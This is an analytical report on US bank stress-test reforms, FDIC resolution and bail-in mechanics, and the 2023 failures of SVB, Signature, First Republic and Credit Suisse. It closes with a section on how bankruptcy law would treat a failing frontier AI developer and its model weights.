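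On the other hand, outsiders can correct a mistake in a published model. A bank whose borrowers are safer than average could show that the model overstates its losses, and an economist could show that it understates another bank's. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), a member of its board argued that greater transparency would increase confidence that the test was fair, and that public feedback would help improve the models. Barr expects the feedback to be one-sided. Banks have an incentive to report errors that raise their capital requirements but not errors that lower them, so each round of comments could weaken the test a little more.

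Stress tests also raise a question of due process, because the result determines a legal requirement, and American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before imposing one. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that banks should be subject to "clearly articulated and transparent rules", as RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025) reported. Her objection has some force, since without such rules a bank has to hold billions of dollars because of a calculation it cannot check.

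Banking trade groups made this argument in a lawsuit in December 2024. The Federal Reserve had just promised, in *Due to evolving legal landscape* (2024), to publish its models and seek comments, citing changes in administrative law. It still defended its existing methods in court at first, and its lawyers warned that full disclosure would let banks improve their results without becoming safer. Warren and Waters quote that warning against the Fed.

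### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to keep its promise, and that day it released detailed documentation of all its models. Under the proposal, it would publish each year's draft scenarios by 15 October of the year before and give the public at least 30 days to comment. It would also take comments on any material change to a model before making it. A change would be material if it moved any one bank's lowest projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average across all banks by at least 0.1 points.

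The Federal Reserve also wanted to change the models. It estimated that the changes would have reduced the average buffer by about 0.23 percentage points in the 2024 and 2025 tests, which would cut total required capital by about 2.2 percent. Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposals, thought this estimate was too low. He calculated that the new models for loan losses, market losses and operational losses (from fraud or lawsuits, for example) alone would have raised projected capital by one percentage point, or about $115 billion.

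The two estimates differ mainly because a new model of banks' income offsets most of that increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, since the income model relies partly on the banks' own estimates and gives them a reason to be optimistic. His concern is plausible, but nobody can check it until banks have reported under the new system for a few years.

Warren and Waters asked the Federal Reserve in April 2026 to withdraw the proposals, which they compared to giving banks both the exam questions and the answers. They estimated in the Senate Banking Committee letter that the riskiest banks' capital cushions would shrink by $35 billion. That figure is somewhat too high because they applied the 2.2 percent reduction to all the capital the banks hold, while the Federal Reserve's estimate referred only to the capital banks must hold, which is less.

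Their comparison with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is more persuasive, because the two companies' regulator published its model and then failed to keep it up to date. But publication alone does not explain the failure, since a regulator can revise a published model and can also neglect a secret one. Europe's scenarios left out a government default and America's left out rising interest rates, and publishing the details of the loss models would not have made either mistake worse. Outsiders might have objected to these omissions if they could have commented on the scenarios. Publication is most dangerous when it also makes the test slow to change, which the new comment periods could do.

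Barr has proposed avoiding the choice by no longer using the test to set each bank's buffer and raising the ordinary capital requirements to make up the difference. The legal argument for publishing the models would disappear, and the Federal Reserve could try several scenarios a year and change them at short notice. Banks would gain much less by gaming the test. He concedes that capital requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely, and he would let regulators set individual requirements in exceptional cases. Any regulator that stress-tested AI developers would face a similar choice between a test that has consequences and one that is hard to prepare for.

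While the Federal Reserve reviewed the comments, it ran the 2026 test largely with the old models. In that test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, less than in any of the previous six tests, when it fell by 1.8 to 2.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because only 22 banks took part in 2025.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement reflects safer banks. The largest favourable change since 2025 came from interest income, which added about half a percentage point. Banks earned more in 2025, and the models project some of those higher earnings into the hypothetical recession, although a real recession might end them. Barr had described the draft 2026 scenario as mild by past standards, while the Federal Reserve described the final version as similar in severity to the previous year's. The Federal Reserve's figures are mixed, with economic output falling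 by 4.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in the 2025 scenario, but commercial property and share prices falling further.

In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) had objected to the decision to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027 because it froze them "at outdated levels". After the test, large banks paid shareholders record sums through dividends and buybacks, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

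The Federal Reserve's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. They also subject banks with large trading businesses to two market shocks a year and count only the larger loss. The Federal Reserve expects capital requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material effect on their overall level. It is also seeking comments on a better way to model non-interest income, where Barr had criticised its reliance on the banks' estimates.

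Barr again cast the only vote against the changes, warning that they would significantly weaken both the test and the banks. The trade groups got most of what they had sued for. On 3 December they told the court they were dropping the case, according to the legal reporter Jon Hill (2026) in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*. The 2027 test will be the first to use models that banks have had a chance to study.

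## Who takes over a failing bank, and with what money?

Stress tests and capital rules make bank failures less likely, but when a bank does fail, somebody has to take charge before its customers and lenders have withdrawn all their money. In the United States this is usually the FDIC, which has done it many times. The legal scholar Jeffery Zhang counts 3,520 American bank failures since 1933, the year Congress created the agency, in *Too Scared to Use* (2026). None of today's eight largest banking groups has failed since they began writing living wills, and the FDIC would need different powers and far more money to handle such a failure.

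### How the FDIC closes an ordinary bank

Before 1933, winding up a failed bank took about six years, and depositors got back only part of their money. They knew this, so they rushed to withdraw their deposits at the first hint of trouble.

When a bank fails, its regulator typically closes it on a Friday evening and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC takes control of the bank, sells what it owns and pays its creditors. Customers can usually use their accounts again by Monday morning. A bankruptcy court could not work that fast. In a reorganisation, for instance, managers normally stay in charge while they negotiate a plan, which creditors vote on before the court confirms it. The FDIC can sell the business first and settle creditors' claims afterwards.

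In 71 percent of the failures Zhang counted, another bank bought the failed bank's assets and took over its deposits. In most of the others, the FDIC paid out the deposits and sold the assets later. The law requires the FDIC to choose whatever costs its insurance fund least. The FDIC can depart from that rule, and protect uninsured depositors, only if the failure threatens the whole financial system. Two-thirds of the members of each board, the FDIC's and the Federal Reserve's, must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the President.

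A large bank is harder to sell in a weekend, because few buyers can afford it and there is more to inspect. The FDIC can run it as a bridge bank until it finds a buyer, but customers and staff may leave before then. Hill, the FDIC's chairman, has said the 2023 failures showed "how costly a bridge bank solution can be". In January 2026 the agency outlined plans to test how quickly banks can fill an online data room for bidders, according to ABA Banking Journal. Hill also wants to charge large banks less for deposit insurance if they give the FDIC faster access to their data and systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026).

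The FDIC needs cash as well as a buyer. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), the 2023 failures put heavy short-term demands on the FDIC's cash, so it has been arranging a way to raise money quickly against a failed bank's assets through the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender.

### Taking over the parent company

Ordinary receivership covers only the insured bank. A group like JPMorgan Chase also has a parent company, securities brokers and foreign subsidiaries. The FDIC needs the Orderly Liquidation Authority to take over the parent. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains how the agency would use this power.

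The approvals resemble those for the exception to the least-cost rule. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the takeover. If the group is mainly a securities broker or an insurer, another federal body takes the FDIC's place in the vote. The Treasury secretary then consults the President and decides. Among other things, the secretary must find that the company is failing or about to fail, that no private solution can prevent its failure, and that bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability.

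If the company's directors object, a federal court in Washington has 24 hours to review the decision. The court can ask only whether the secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the firm is a financial company and that it is failing or about to fail. It can't reconsider whether bankruptcy would have worked. Shareholders therefore have little protection against a mistaken takeover, but a longer hearing would give creditors more time to pull out their money.

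The FDIC would prefer to take over late on a Friday afternoon, after American markets close, but choosing which Friday is harder. If officials act too early, they may destroy a company that could have recovered, and if they wait, the company may use up the cash and capital that an orderly resolution needs. Jarque and Price worry that officials might delay until after an election. They prefer bankruptcy partly because the company itself usually files for it, when it can no longer raise money. But managers can also wait too long, as Lehman's did.

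Once in charge, the FDIC sets up a bridge company and transfers to it almost everything the parent owns, mainly shares in its subsidiaries and loans to them. The FDIC does not need the consent of customers, other regulators or a court to do this. It replaces the board and chief executive, choosing from a list of candidates it has already vetted. By law, it must remove executives who were responsible for the failure, and it can reclaim some of their pay. Most other employees stay. The new managers run the business from day to day, while the FDIC keeps control of major decisions such as which subsidiaries to sell.

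The parent's shares and most of its unsecured debts stay behind in the receivership, so its investors bear the losses.

### How a bail-in works

Suppose a parent company owns one bank with $1,000 billion of assets. The bank has $820 billion of deposits and short-term debt. The parent has borrowed another $100 billion from investors, repayable after several years, and lent it to the bank. Shareholders have supplied the remaining $80 billion. The bank then loses $110 billion on its loans.

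| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 890 | 890 |
| Deposits and short-term debt | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Parent's long-term debt | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Equity | 80 | −30 | 70 |

The loss wipes out the shareholders' $80 billion and leaves the group owing $30 billion more than it owns. The FDIC takes over the parent, and the new bridge company cancels the $100 billion that the bank owes it. The bank now has $890 billion of assets and owes $820 billion, which leaves $70 billion of capital. The bank stays open, and its depositors and short-term lenders lose nothing.

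The parent's old shareholders get nothing. Its bondholders lose $30 billion, and their other $70 billion of debt becomes equity in the restructured company. They get their shares only after independent valuers and auditors establish what the company is worth, which the FDIC expects to take at least nine months.

This may still be better for bondholders than bankruptcy. If a disorderly sale reduced the value of the bank's assets by another 10 percent, they would fetch $801 billion. That is less than the bank owes its depositors and short-term lenders, so the bondholders would get nothing. Lehman's unsecured creditors had recovered an average of 28 percent of their accepted claims by March 2014, according to Jarque and Price.

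A bail-in fails if the loss is too large. A loss of $200 billion would exhaust the bank's equity and long-term debt and leave it $20 billion short. Even a loss of $150 billion would leave it with only $30 billion of capital, or 3.5 percent of its assets, which might not satisfy regulators or persuade lenders to stay. The FDIC acknowledges that it might then have to put some subsidiaries through separate proceedings, which the parent-only strategy is meant to avoid.

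Arthur Wilmarth, in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, argues that imposing losses on the parent company's investors will not provide enough money. Nobody can know this in advance, because it depends on how much the bank has lost by the time officials act. Stress tests give some idea of likely losses, but a large bank that needs a takeover has probably lost more than its test projected.

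### What has to be in place beforehand

The $100 billion of long-term debt in the example can absorb losses only because the parent borrowed it before the crisis. No sensible investor would lend on those terms to a company about to fail. Since 2017 the Federal Reserve has therefore required the eight largest American banking groups, and the US parents of some foreign ones, to keep a minimum amount of such debt. It also bars these parents from issuing short-term debt to outsiders and limits their derivatives, because those creditors might run or be hard to impose losses on. Other rules limit how much of this debt the largest banks can hold in one another, so that a bail-in at one does not cause large losses at the others.

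The rescued bank also needs cash. Suppose customers and lenders withdraw $150 billion and the bank has only $60 billion in cash. If it sold loans at 80 cents on the dollar to raise the other $90 billion, it would lose $22.5 billion, almost a third of its new capital. To prevent such sales, Dodd-Frank provides for an Orderly Liquidation Fund at the Treasury. The FDIC can borrow from it once the Treasury secretary has agreed to a plan for the resolution.

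At first the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the failed company's total assets, as shown in its latest accounts. In the example, that is $100 billion, enough to cover the withdrawals. To borrow more, or for longer than 30 days, the agency needs the secretary to approve a repayment plan. The limit then rises to 90 percent of the current value of the assets available for repayment, or at most $801 billion here. The interest rate includes a surcharge to encourage quick repayment. If the failed company can't repay the loan, the FDIC must collect the rest from other large financial companies.

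Writing in 2015, before the debt rule took effect, Jarque and Price called the fund a "side door" to a rescue. They argued that it encourages creditors to expect protection, even though taxpayers don't ultimately pay for it. In the example, the parent's bondholders would still lose $30 billion, so they have good reason to watch what the bank does. Depositors and short-term lenders have less reason to, since the fund's loan lets them withdraw in full. This is a drawback of the fund, although these creditors are also the ones whose panic could make the bank fail.

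Finally, the bank has to keep its contracts. Bankruptcy law let Lehman's derivatives partners cancel theirs when it failed. Under the Orderly Liquidation Authority, a failed firm's trading partners must wait one business day, and if the FDIC moves the contracts to a bridge company or another suitable firm by then, they can't use the failure as grounds to cancel. In a parent-only takeover, most derivatives belong to subsidiaries that have not failed. The subsidiaries' trading partners might still try to cancel because the parent had guaranteed the contracts, but the same pause prevents this.

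A court in London or Tokyo might not enforce an American pause. Since 2017, regulators have therefore required the largest banks to write similar terms into the contracts themselves, and most did so by signing a standard industry agreement. The largest banks have also rewritten their important service contracts with ordinary suppliers with a similar aim. Regulators have also recommended that subsidiaries providing critical services hold enough money to operate for six months without help from the parent.

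### Britain, the European Union and the shared standard

The Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes* call for similar powers in every country with large banks. Authorities should be able to replace managers, move business to a bridge institution, write down debt and briefly stop trading partners from cancelling contracts. No creditor should end up worse off than in an ordinary liquidation. The standard is not legally binding, so each country has to pass its own laws.

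In Britain the Bank of England decides how to resolve a bank once its supervisory arm has found that the bank is failing or likely to fail. The Bank of England consults the Treasury but does not need anything like the American series of votes. Like some other foreign authorities, it would bail in the existing company around the time of failure instead of first moving the business to a bridge company.

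In the eurozone, the central authority is the Single Resolution Board (SRB). It draws up a resolution scheme, usually after the European Central Bank has found that a bank is failing. The European Commission and sometimes national governments then have 24 hours to object. The SRB also controls a fund of roughly €80 billion that banks have paid for. Unlike the American fund, it can help cover a bank's losses, but generally only after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to 8 percent of the bank's liabilities and capital.

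In June 2017 the SRB used its powers on Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank that was running out of cash. It wiped out the shareholders and sold the bank overnight to a larger rival, Santander, for €1. The branches opened as usual the next morning. The sale avoided the slower work of restructuring the bank, but it depended on finding a buyer that was willing and large enough.

Global banks are harder to handle because a foreign government may seize the local subsidiary's assets if it fears that the parent's home authority will neglect local depositors. That could bring down the rest of the group. To make this less likely, some countries require the parent to place loss-absorbing debt in the local subsidiary beforehand, which the parent can cancel if the subsidiary gets into trouble, as in the example. Authorities also meet regularly to discuss plans for individual banks, and the FDIC and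 the SRB signed a cooperation arrangement for this purpose (RegReport, 2017).

### Practising for a failure that has not happened

Senior American and British officials held their first joint exercise in 2014. The European authorities joined in October 2016, after their staff took part in a practice round earlier that year, according to the SRB's *U.S., European Officials to Hold Planned Coordination Exercise on Cross-Border Resolution Planning*. There had been six such events by the time of the April 2022 exercise (SRB, 2022). The SRB (2026) announced another for 18 April 2026 in Washington, involving the heads of the resolution authorities, central bankers and finance ministry officials. These announcements state the officials' aims, but they were published too early to report what went wrong.

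The Bank of England publishes more about individual banks. Each major British bank assesses whether, in a resolution, it would have enough money, could keep operating, and could coordinate and communicate with everyone involved. The Bank then reviews the answers. In its first resolvability assessment, in 2022, it concluded that a major bank could enter resolution safely, but it found shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. Naming them gave those banks a reason to improve. However, the process starts with banks assessing themselves, and a desk exercise can't show how frightened customers would behave.

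The SRB gave banks until the end of 2023 to meet its general expectations for resolvability, and has since focused more on testing whether they can carry out their plans. Its early assessments found that banks had made good progress on loss-absorbing debt but had more work to do on cash and on how to break up a bank. Moore & Van Allen reports that exercises at the largest banks in the United States have shown that these banks could speed up asset sales, delay less important payments and draw on backup sources of cash.

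Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, conceded in 2024 that until his agency had resolved one of the largest American banks, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Zhang thinks officials are very unlikely to try the Orderly Liquidation Authority for the first time during a panic, because a mistake could cause a recession and guarantees have worked before. He also points out that the authority deals with one company at a time, while a panic may need a measure that reassures everybody at once.

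His remedy is to extend the system to banks just below the largest, so that officials can gain experience no exercise can give them, from real failures where less is at stake. But the FDIC considers ordinary receivership generally better for large regional banks, because almost all their business is inside the insured bank. Officials might therefore be practising on banks that don't need the new power, and would learn less about the foreign subsidiaries and securities businesses that make the largest groups hard to resolve.

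## Did the plans work when banks failed in 2023?

The FDIC gained some experience resolving large regional banks in the spring of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed in March, and First Republic Bank failed on 1 May. These were the second to fourth largest bank failures in American history. In Switzerland, Credit Suisse also collapsed, one of the 30 banks that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed as systemically important worldwide. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes these events as the first real test of the international resolution rules on a larger scale.

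The authorities had made some preparations for all four failures, but they used a standard method only at First Republic and improvised at the other three banks.

| Bank | Plan | What the authorities did | Prepared option they passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVB | First plan filed December 2022, review unfinished | Protected all deposits, ran a bridge bank, sold it after 16 days | Selling the bank or its parts without a special guarantee |
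| Signature | None, first plan due June 2023 | Protected all deposits, ran a bridge bank, sold most of it after 8 days | Liquidation |
| First Republic | Third plan filed December 2022, review unfinished | Sold it to JPMorgan Chase on the day it closed | None |
| Credit Suisse | Swiss regulator approved its emergency plans in 2022 | Arranged a merger with UBS, with public support | Bail-in through the parent company |

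### Three American banks

SVB served technology companies, many of which deposited far more than the $250,000 that insurance covers, so more than 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured. Over 40 percent of its assets were bonds and similar investments that it planned to hold to maturity, and these lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had to raise money to cover billions of dollars in losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw on Thursday, and California's regulator closed the bank on Friday. By comparison, Zhang notes that Continental Illinois lost about 30 percent of its funding over ten days in 1984.

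The FDIC learned of SVB's possible failure only the day before it happened, according to *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The FDIC's model timeline allowed six months of heightened monitoring, followed by up to 90 days of final preparation. SVB had been on the FDIC's watch list for almost eleven months but never reached the heightened monitoring stage.

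On Friday the FDIC moved SVB's insured deposits into a temporary bank. A company with $10 million in its account could count on $250,000 of it, and the rest depended on how much SVB's assets sold for. Uninsured depositors at other banks began to wonder whether their banks would fail too. New York's regulator closed Signature on Sunday, two days after the FDIC heard that the bank might fail.

That evening the authorities invoked the exception to the least-cost rule and protected every deposit at both banks. The Federal Reserve also offered one-year loans to eligible banks that could pledge suitable assets. The FDIC then moved both banks' business into bridge banks and looked for buyers. SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion. In most years, all bank failures together cost the fund roughly $1 billion or less.

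SVB's plan had proposed selling the bank whole or in parts. The FDIC eventually sold it, but only after the government had stopped the run by guaranteeing deposits, which the plan had not foreseen. The government rescued the depositors but not the bank, whose owners got no such protection.

First Republic began losing deposits heavily on the day SVB failed, but it survived for another seven weeks. The FDIC monitored it closely for 48 days and started looking for a buyer on 27 April. California's regulator closed the bank four days later. JPMorgan took over all the deposits, and the government did not need to invoke the exception. Some of the FDIC staff who normally close banks had read First Republic's plan and had time to write a strategy for its failure, neither of which was true at SVB. The extra weeks may have mattered more than the plan, and by then banks could also borrow from the Federal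 Reserve's new programme.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had performed poorly for more than a decade when SVB's failure set off a new run on it. Unlike SVB, it had detailed plans that its regulator, FINMA, had reviewed. In 2022 FINMA called the bank's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement", although some work on valuation and restructuring remained. The Swiss authorities had prepared a bail-in through the parent company for use in a full resolution.

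On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities instead announced a merger with UBS, on which Credit Suisse's shareholders did not get a vote. UBS was reluctant and obtained generous terms. The Swiss National Bank provided $108 billion of liquidity support, and the government agreed to cover up to about $10 billion of losses on Credit Suisse's assets. The authorities also wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse bonds while leaving its shareholders with something, although shareholders normally lose their money before bondholders do.

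The FSB's review, which Zhang quotes, found that the authorities could have carried out the prepared resolution. They preferred the merger because it offered immediate certainty. They worried that losses for bondholders would cause trouble elsewhere, that customers might not trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse on its own, and that the bail-in might go wrong. According to Gould, the Swiss finance minister said soon afterwards that winding up the bank according to plan would have been legal, but that "the economic damage would be considerable".

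### Why the plans went unused

Officials may set a bank's plan aside because it contains too little information about the bank, because they cannot carry it out in time, because it was written for a different crisis, or because they prefer to arrange a rescue. A better plan would not solve all four problems.

Lack of information was most serious at SVB and Signature. SVB's plan did not name possible buyers or explain how much cash the bank would need in a crisis. Officials told the inspector general that the plan was immature because it had not been through several rounds of FDIC review, and that this made the bank harder to resolve. The staff who normally close banks received the plan the day before SVB failed. The pause in filing that began in 2018 was partly to blame. Without it, SVB would probably have filed its first plan in 2019 and Signature in 2021.

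The FDIC also had too few people and too little practice to act quickly. In February 2023, 28 of the 97 positions in the branch that prepares for large failures were vacant. The branch had drafted procedures for large regional banks six months earlier, but the drafts still contained 35 gaps that staff had marked as critical. Another division, which had long experience of closing smaller banks, was generally unfamiliar with the drafts and used its own procedures. The two groups had never tested the drafts in a joint exercise. During the failures, they duplicated work and sent the banks overlapping requests for data.

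Some preparations saved time. The FDIC had templates for setting up a bridge bank and a programme for finding executives, so it could open two bridge banks within days and put experienced people in charge. It also quickly offered thousands of employees extra pay to stay. Staff could use these tools at any large bank, but they had to read and check SVB's plan before relying on it.

The FDIC had also planned for the wrong kind of failure, even though its own officials had seen the danger. Gruenberg warned in 2019 that large regional banks relied heavily on uninsured deposits and could be very hard to resolve. In November 2022 a senior official told an advisory committee that such a bank would probably fail quickly, through a run. The agency's procedures still relied on having months to assign and train people. Also in November 2022, its staff discussed how Signature might fail and concluded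 that they would probably liquidate it. Liquidation could have been reasonable if Signature had failed alone, but it failed two days after SVB, when losses for its uninsured depositors could have spread the panic.

Zhang puts most weight on the fourth explanation, that officials prefer a rescue. The FDIC had collected 914 resolution plans from 163 institutions by the end of 2023, yet American and Swiss officials both chose rescues during the panic. He argues that they could not tell whether the trouble was confined to one bank or affected the whole system. SVB's unusual combination of uninsured deposits and falling bond values suggested an isolated problem, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds. Wealthy investors were also demanding help. On the Friday SVB closed, David Sacks publicly called on the government to declare all deposits safe before Monday.

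Officials might choose the guarantee even if letting uninsured depositors take losses would probably cost less. Suppose the guarantee costs $20 billion for certain. Letting depositors take losses costs $5 billion if other banks' customers stay calm, but another $500 billion in economic damage if they panic. With a 5 percent chance of panic, the expected cost of letting depositors take losses is $30 billion. It falls below the cost of the guarantee only if the chance of panic is under 3 percent. This calculation leaves out moral hazard, but that harm comes later and may fall to other officials.

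Zhang hopes practice would make officials less afraid of resolution. He points out that the Federal Reserve took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes during the 2008 crisis but launched thirteen in two months during the pandemic, because it had templates and experience. This is good evidence that practice helps, but the Federal Reserve was practising rescues, which made them easier to choose the next time.

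Credit Suisse is Zhang's strongest example, because the Swiss authorities had information, legal powers and an approved plan. But he goes too far when he calls its failure isolated and no threat to the wider system. By his own account, fear had spread from SVB to Europe, so the Swiss had some reason to worry that losses for Credit Suisse's bondholders would spread it further.

### Were the strictest rules tested?

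We can learn less from the American failures about living wills and the Orderly Liquidation Authority than Zhang suggests. He argues that the FDIC could have used that authority to keep SVB's main operations running. But the authority doesn't cover insured banks, as FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2023) points out, so the FDIC could at most have used it to take over SVB's parent company.

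That might not have helped much, because regulators did not require SVB's parent to hold enough long-term debt for a bail-in. SVB's plan also came under the FDIC's rule for insured banks, not section 165(d), and the Federal Reserve had not yet required the bank to take its stress test.

In its October 2023 review, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2023) concluded that a bank can be systemically important when it fails even if it is not on the global list of systemically important banks. It said authorities should consider whether more banks need resolution plans and loss-absorbing debt. It also called for temporary public lending to banks in resolution, and for banks to be ready to use it.

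The largest American banks stayed sound, and JPMorgan was strong enough to buy First Republic. This is some evidence for the capital rules and stress tests that applied to them. But frightened depositors may also have moved their money to these banks because they believed the government would never let them fail. If so, the living wills had not convinced depositors that a large bank could fail in an orderly way.

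Credit Suisse is better evidence that preparation was useful. The Swiss authorities had a workable alternative to the merger, and they wiped out $17 billion of bonds to absorb losses, even though they never carried out the planned bail-in. But they still provided public support, which the planned resolution was supposed to make unnecessary.

The FDIC might not have been ready to use the Orderly Liquidation Authority even if the authority had applied. The agency's inspector general found in September 2023 that, after more than twelve years with this authority, the FDIC had only high-level procedures for taking over a large bank's parent company. It had not finished the detailed procedures, fully defined staff roles, or written a plan for several large firms failing at once. For insurers, brokers and other financial companies that are not banks, even the high-level procedures were incomplete.

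This was partly because other work kept taking priority. In 2015 and 2016 senior executives assigned most of the responsible office's staff to review large banks' living wills, which slowed preparations for using the FDIC's own takeover powers. From 2020 to 2022 staff turned to regional banks, which the agency's leaders considered more likely to fail during the pandemic. Staff had not finished those preparations when regional banks failed in 2023.

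These findings make officials' reluctance look more reasonable than the title of Zhang's article, *Too Scared to Use*, implies. It is sensible to avoid a tool in a panic if its users lack instructions. The FDIC accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations and planned to carry them out by the end of 2025. The inspector general lists four as open, including one to complete the written procedures.

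### What changed, and what regulators are now undoing

In July 2024 the FDIC tightened its rule for insured banks. Those with at least $100 billion in assets had to file full plans and be tested regularly on, for example, whether they could keep critical services running and give buyers the data they needed at short notice. The agency accepted 11 recommendations from the inspector general's later report and aimed to complete them by 30 June 2026. It began involving both of its divisions in reviewing plans. It also decided to put a committee in charge of strategy, because in 2023 some staff had not known who was leading the response.

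Five days before that deadline, the FDIC's board proposed the much lighter rule described earlier, under which the agency would no longer judge whether a bank's plan is credible. The inspector general had thought it would have helped in 2023 if the plans had been better and more of the FDIC's staff had read them.

Gould, who voted for the proposal, is right that nobody closed SVB by following its plan. But FDIC officials said the plan was poor partly because they had not yet had several rounds to criticise it, and the proposal would weaken that feedback. Checking that a bank has supplied the required information might catch a missing list of buyers, if the FDIC still asks for one, but not an unrealistic estimate of the cash the bank would need. The FDIC also plans to test how quickly banks can provide data to bidders, which would address one of the main problems of 2023.

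The FSB, by contrast, reaffirmed its international standard in December 2023 and promised further work on putting it into practice (FSB, 2023). It has since stressed that any financial institution whose failure could be systemic should be subject to a resolution regime, according to Finadium's *FSB flags resolution and LAC rules for “banks systemic in failure”*.

Switzerland now has only one very large bank. After the merger, UBS's balance sheet was about twice the country's annual economic output. If UBS fails, no other Swiss bank will be large enough to buy it, so the authorities will have to find a foreign buyer, support it with public money or carry out the kind of bail-in they avoided in 2023.

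## How is a failing AI developer unlike a failing bank?

Swiss authorities at least have legal powers to take over UBS, whereas American authorities have none over a frontier AI developer, because the Orderly Liquidation Authority covers only financial companies. A developer that ran out of money would go through ordinary bankruptcy, as Lehman did, but a solvent developer with a dangerous model would not. Insolvency is the closer match to a bank failure, although an insolvent developer's model weights still raise problems that a bank's loans do not.

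### What a bankruptcy court would do

Lawyers have few AI bankruptcies to learn from. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, the first prominent AI bankruptcy of recent years, Builder.ai's in June 2025, mostly concerned allegations that the company had exaggerated its technology. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues discuss companies that adapt or rent somebody else's model, but deliberately leave out those that develop and provide their own, as frontier developers do.

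Companies that hope to reorganise, or to sell themselves as a working business, usually file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code. The managers who stay on control the company's property for the benefit of its creditors. They need a judge's approval for major decisions, and a committee of large unsecured creditors oversees them. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee replaces the managers and sells the company's assets.

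A developer's largest creditors could well be the companies that supply its computing power. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors all at once, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. In a bankruptcy, these suppliers might also sit on the creditors' committee and bid for the model.

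A bankrupt AI developer's most valuable asset would probably be its model weights. Companies usually protect weights as trade secrets, and that protection lasts only while the company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. With a judge's approval, the managers or trustee can sell the weights under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, often free of creditors' earlier claims. They are supposed to get as much as they can for creditors, so the highest bidder would usually win, although a judge can approve a lower offer that is more certain to go through. Competition authorities might object to a sale to a rival, and the President can block a foreign purchase on national security grounds. Neither check would establish whether an American buyer could guard the weights properly.

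Anthropic has unusual rules about who controls it. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who will make up most of the board. These rights are part of the company's share structure, so they would not bind someone who bought only the model weights.

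The buyer would not inherit the seller's safety promises either, unless it agreed to them. Congress has made an exception for personal data. A bankrupt company cannot sell its customers' personal information in breach of its privacy policy unless the court appoints an ombudsman, holds a hearing and finds no sign that the sale would break other laws. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened under these rules, and the court eventually approved a sale to a nonprofit affiliated with the founder. Baker Donelson notes that the court considered only the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the filing, not the company's statements on its website over the years.

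Congress has written no such rule for safety policies. Even if it extended the privacy rule to them, a developer could weaken its policy the day before filing for bankruptcy. Laws that apply directly to the buyer are more dependable. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires safety testing and incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models. But as Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, such laws would largely not apply to a company that used a model only for its own work.

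Under section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company can keep the contracts it wants and reject the others. If it rejects a compute contract, the supplier can claim damages as an unsecured creditor but may recover only part of them. If the company keeps the contract, it must pay in full and accept all the terms.

This choice could help a developer stay open, because serving customers takes much less computing power than developing new models. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A bankrupt developer with similar finances could stop training and still pay to run its model, if its suppliers agreed to smaller contracts. They would have some reason to agree, since the developer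 could otherwise reject the contracts. A developer whose revenue had collapsed would need new loans, which Chafetz and colleagues expect to be hard to get if it is unclear what the company owns.

Customers have less protection than they may assume. A hospital that licenses a copy of the weights and runs it on its own computers could probably keep using it under section 365(n), as long as the hospital continued to pay. But most customers of frontier developers have only the right to send requests to a model that the developer runs, and Baker Donelson doubts that the section covers such access. If the developer rejected the contract, a hospital with only this kind of access might have a claim for damages but no working model.

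Bankruptcy law does not require anyone to keep the staff who test a model or guard its weights, though it gives priority to some unpaid wages. Baker Donelson observes that distressed companies have often already cut security staff and spending. Creditors have some reason to pay for security, because a stolen model is worth less and may lose its protection as a trade secret. They have much less reason to pay for people who check whether the model helps users make weapons, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm from those weapons.

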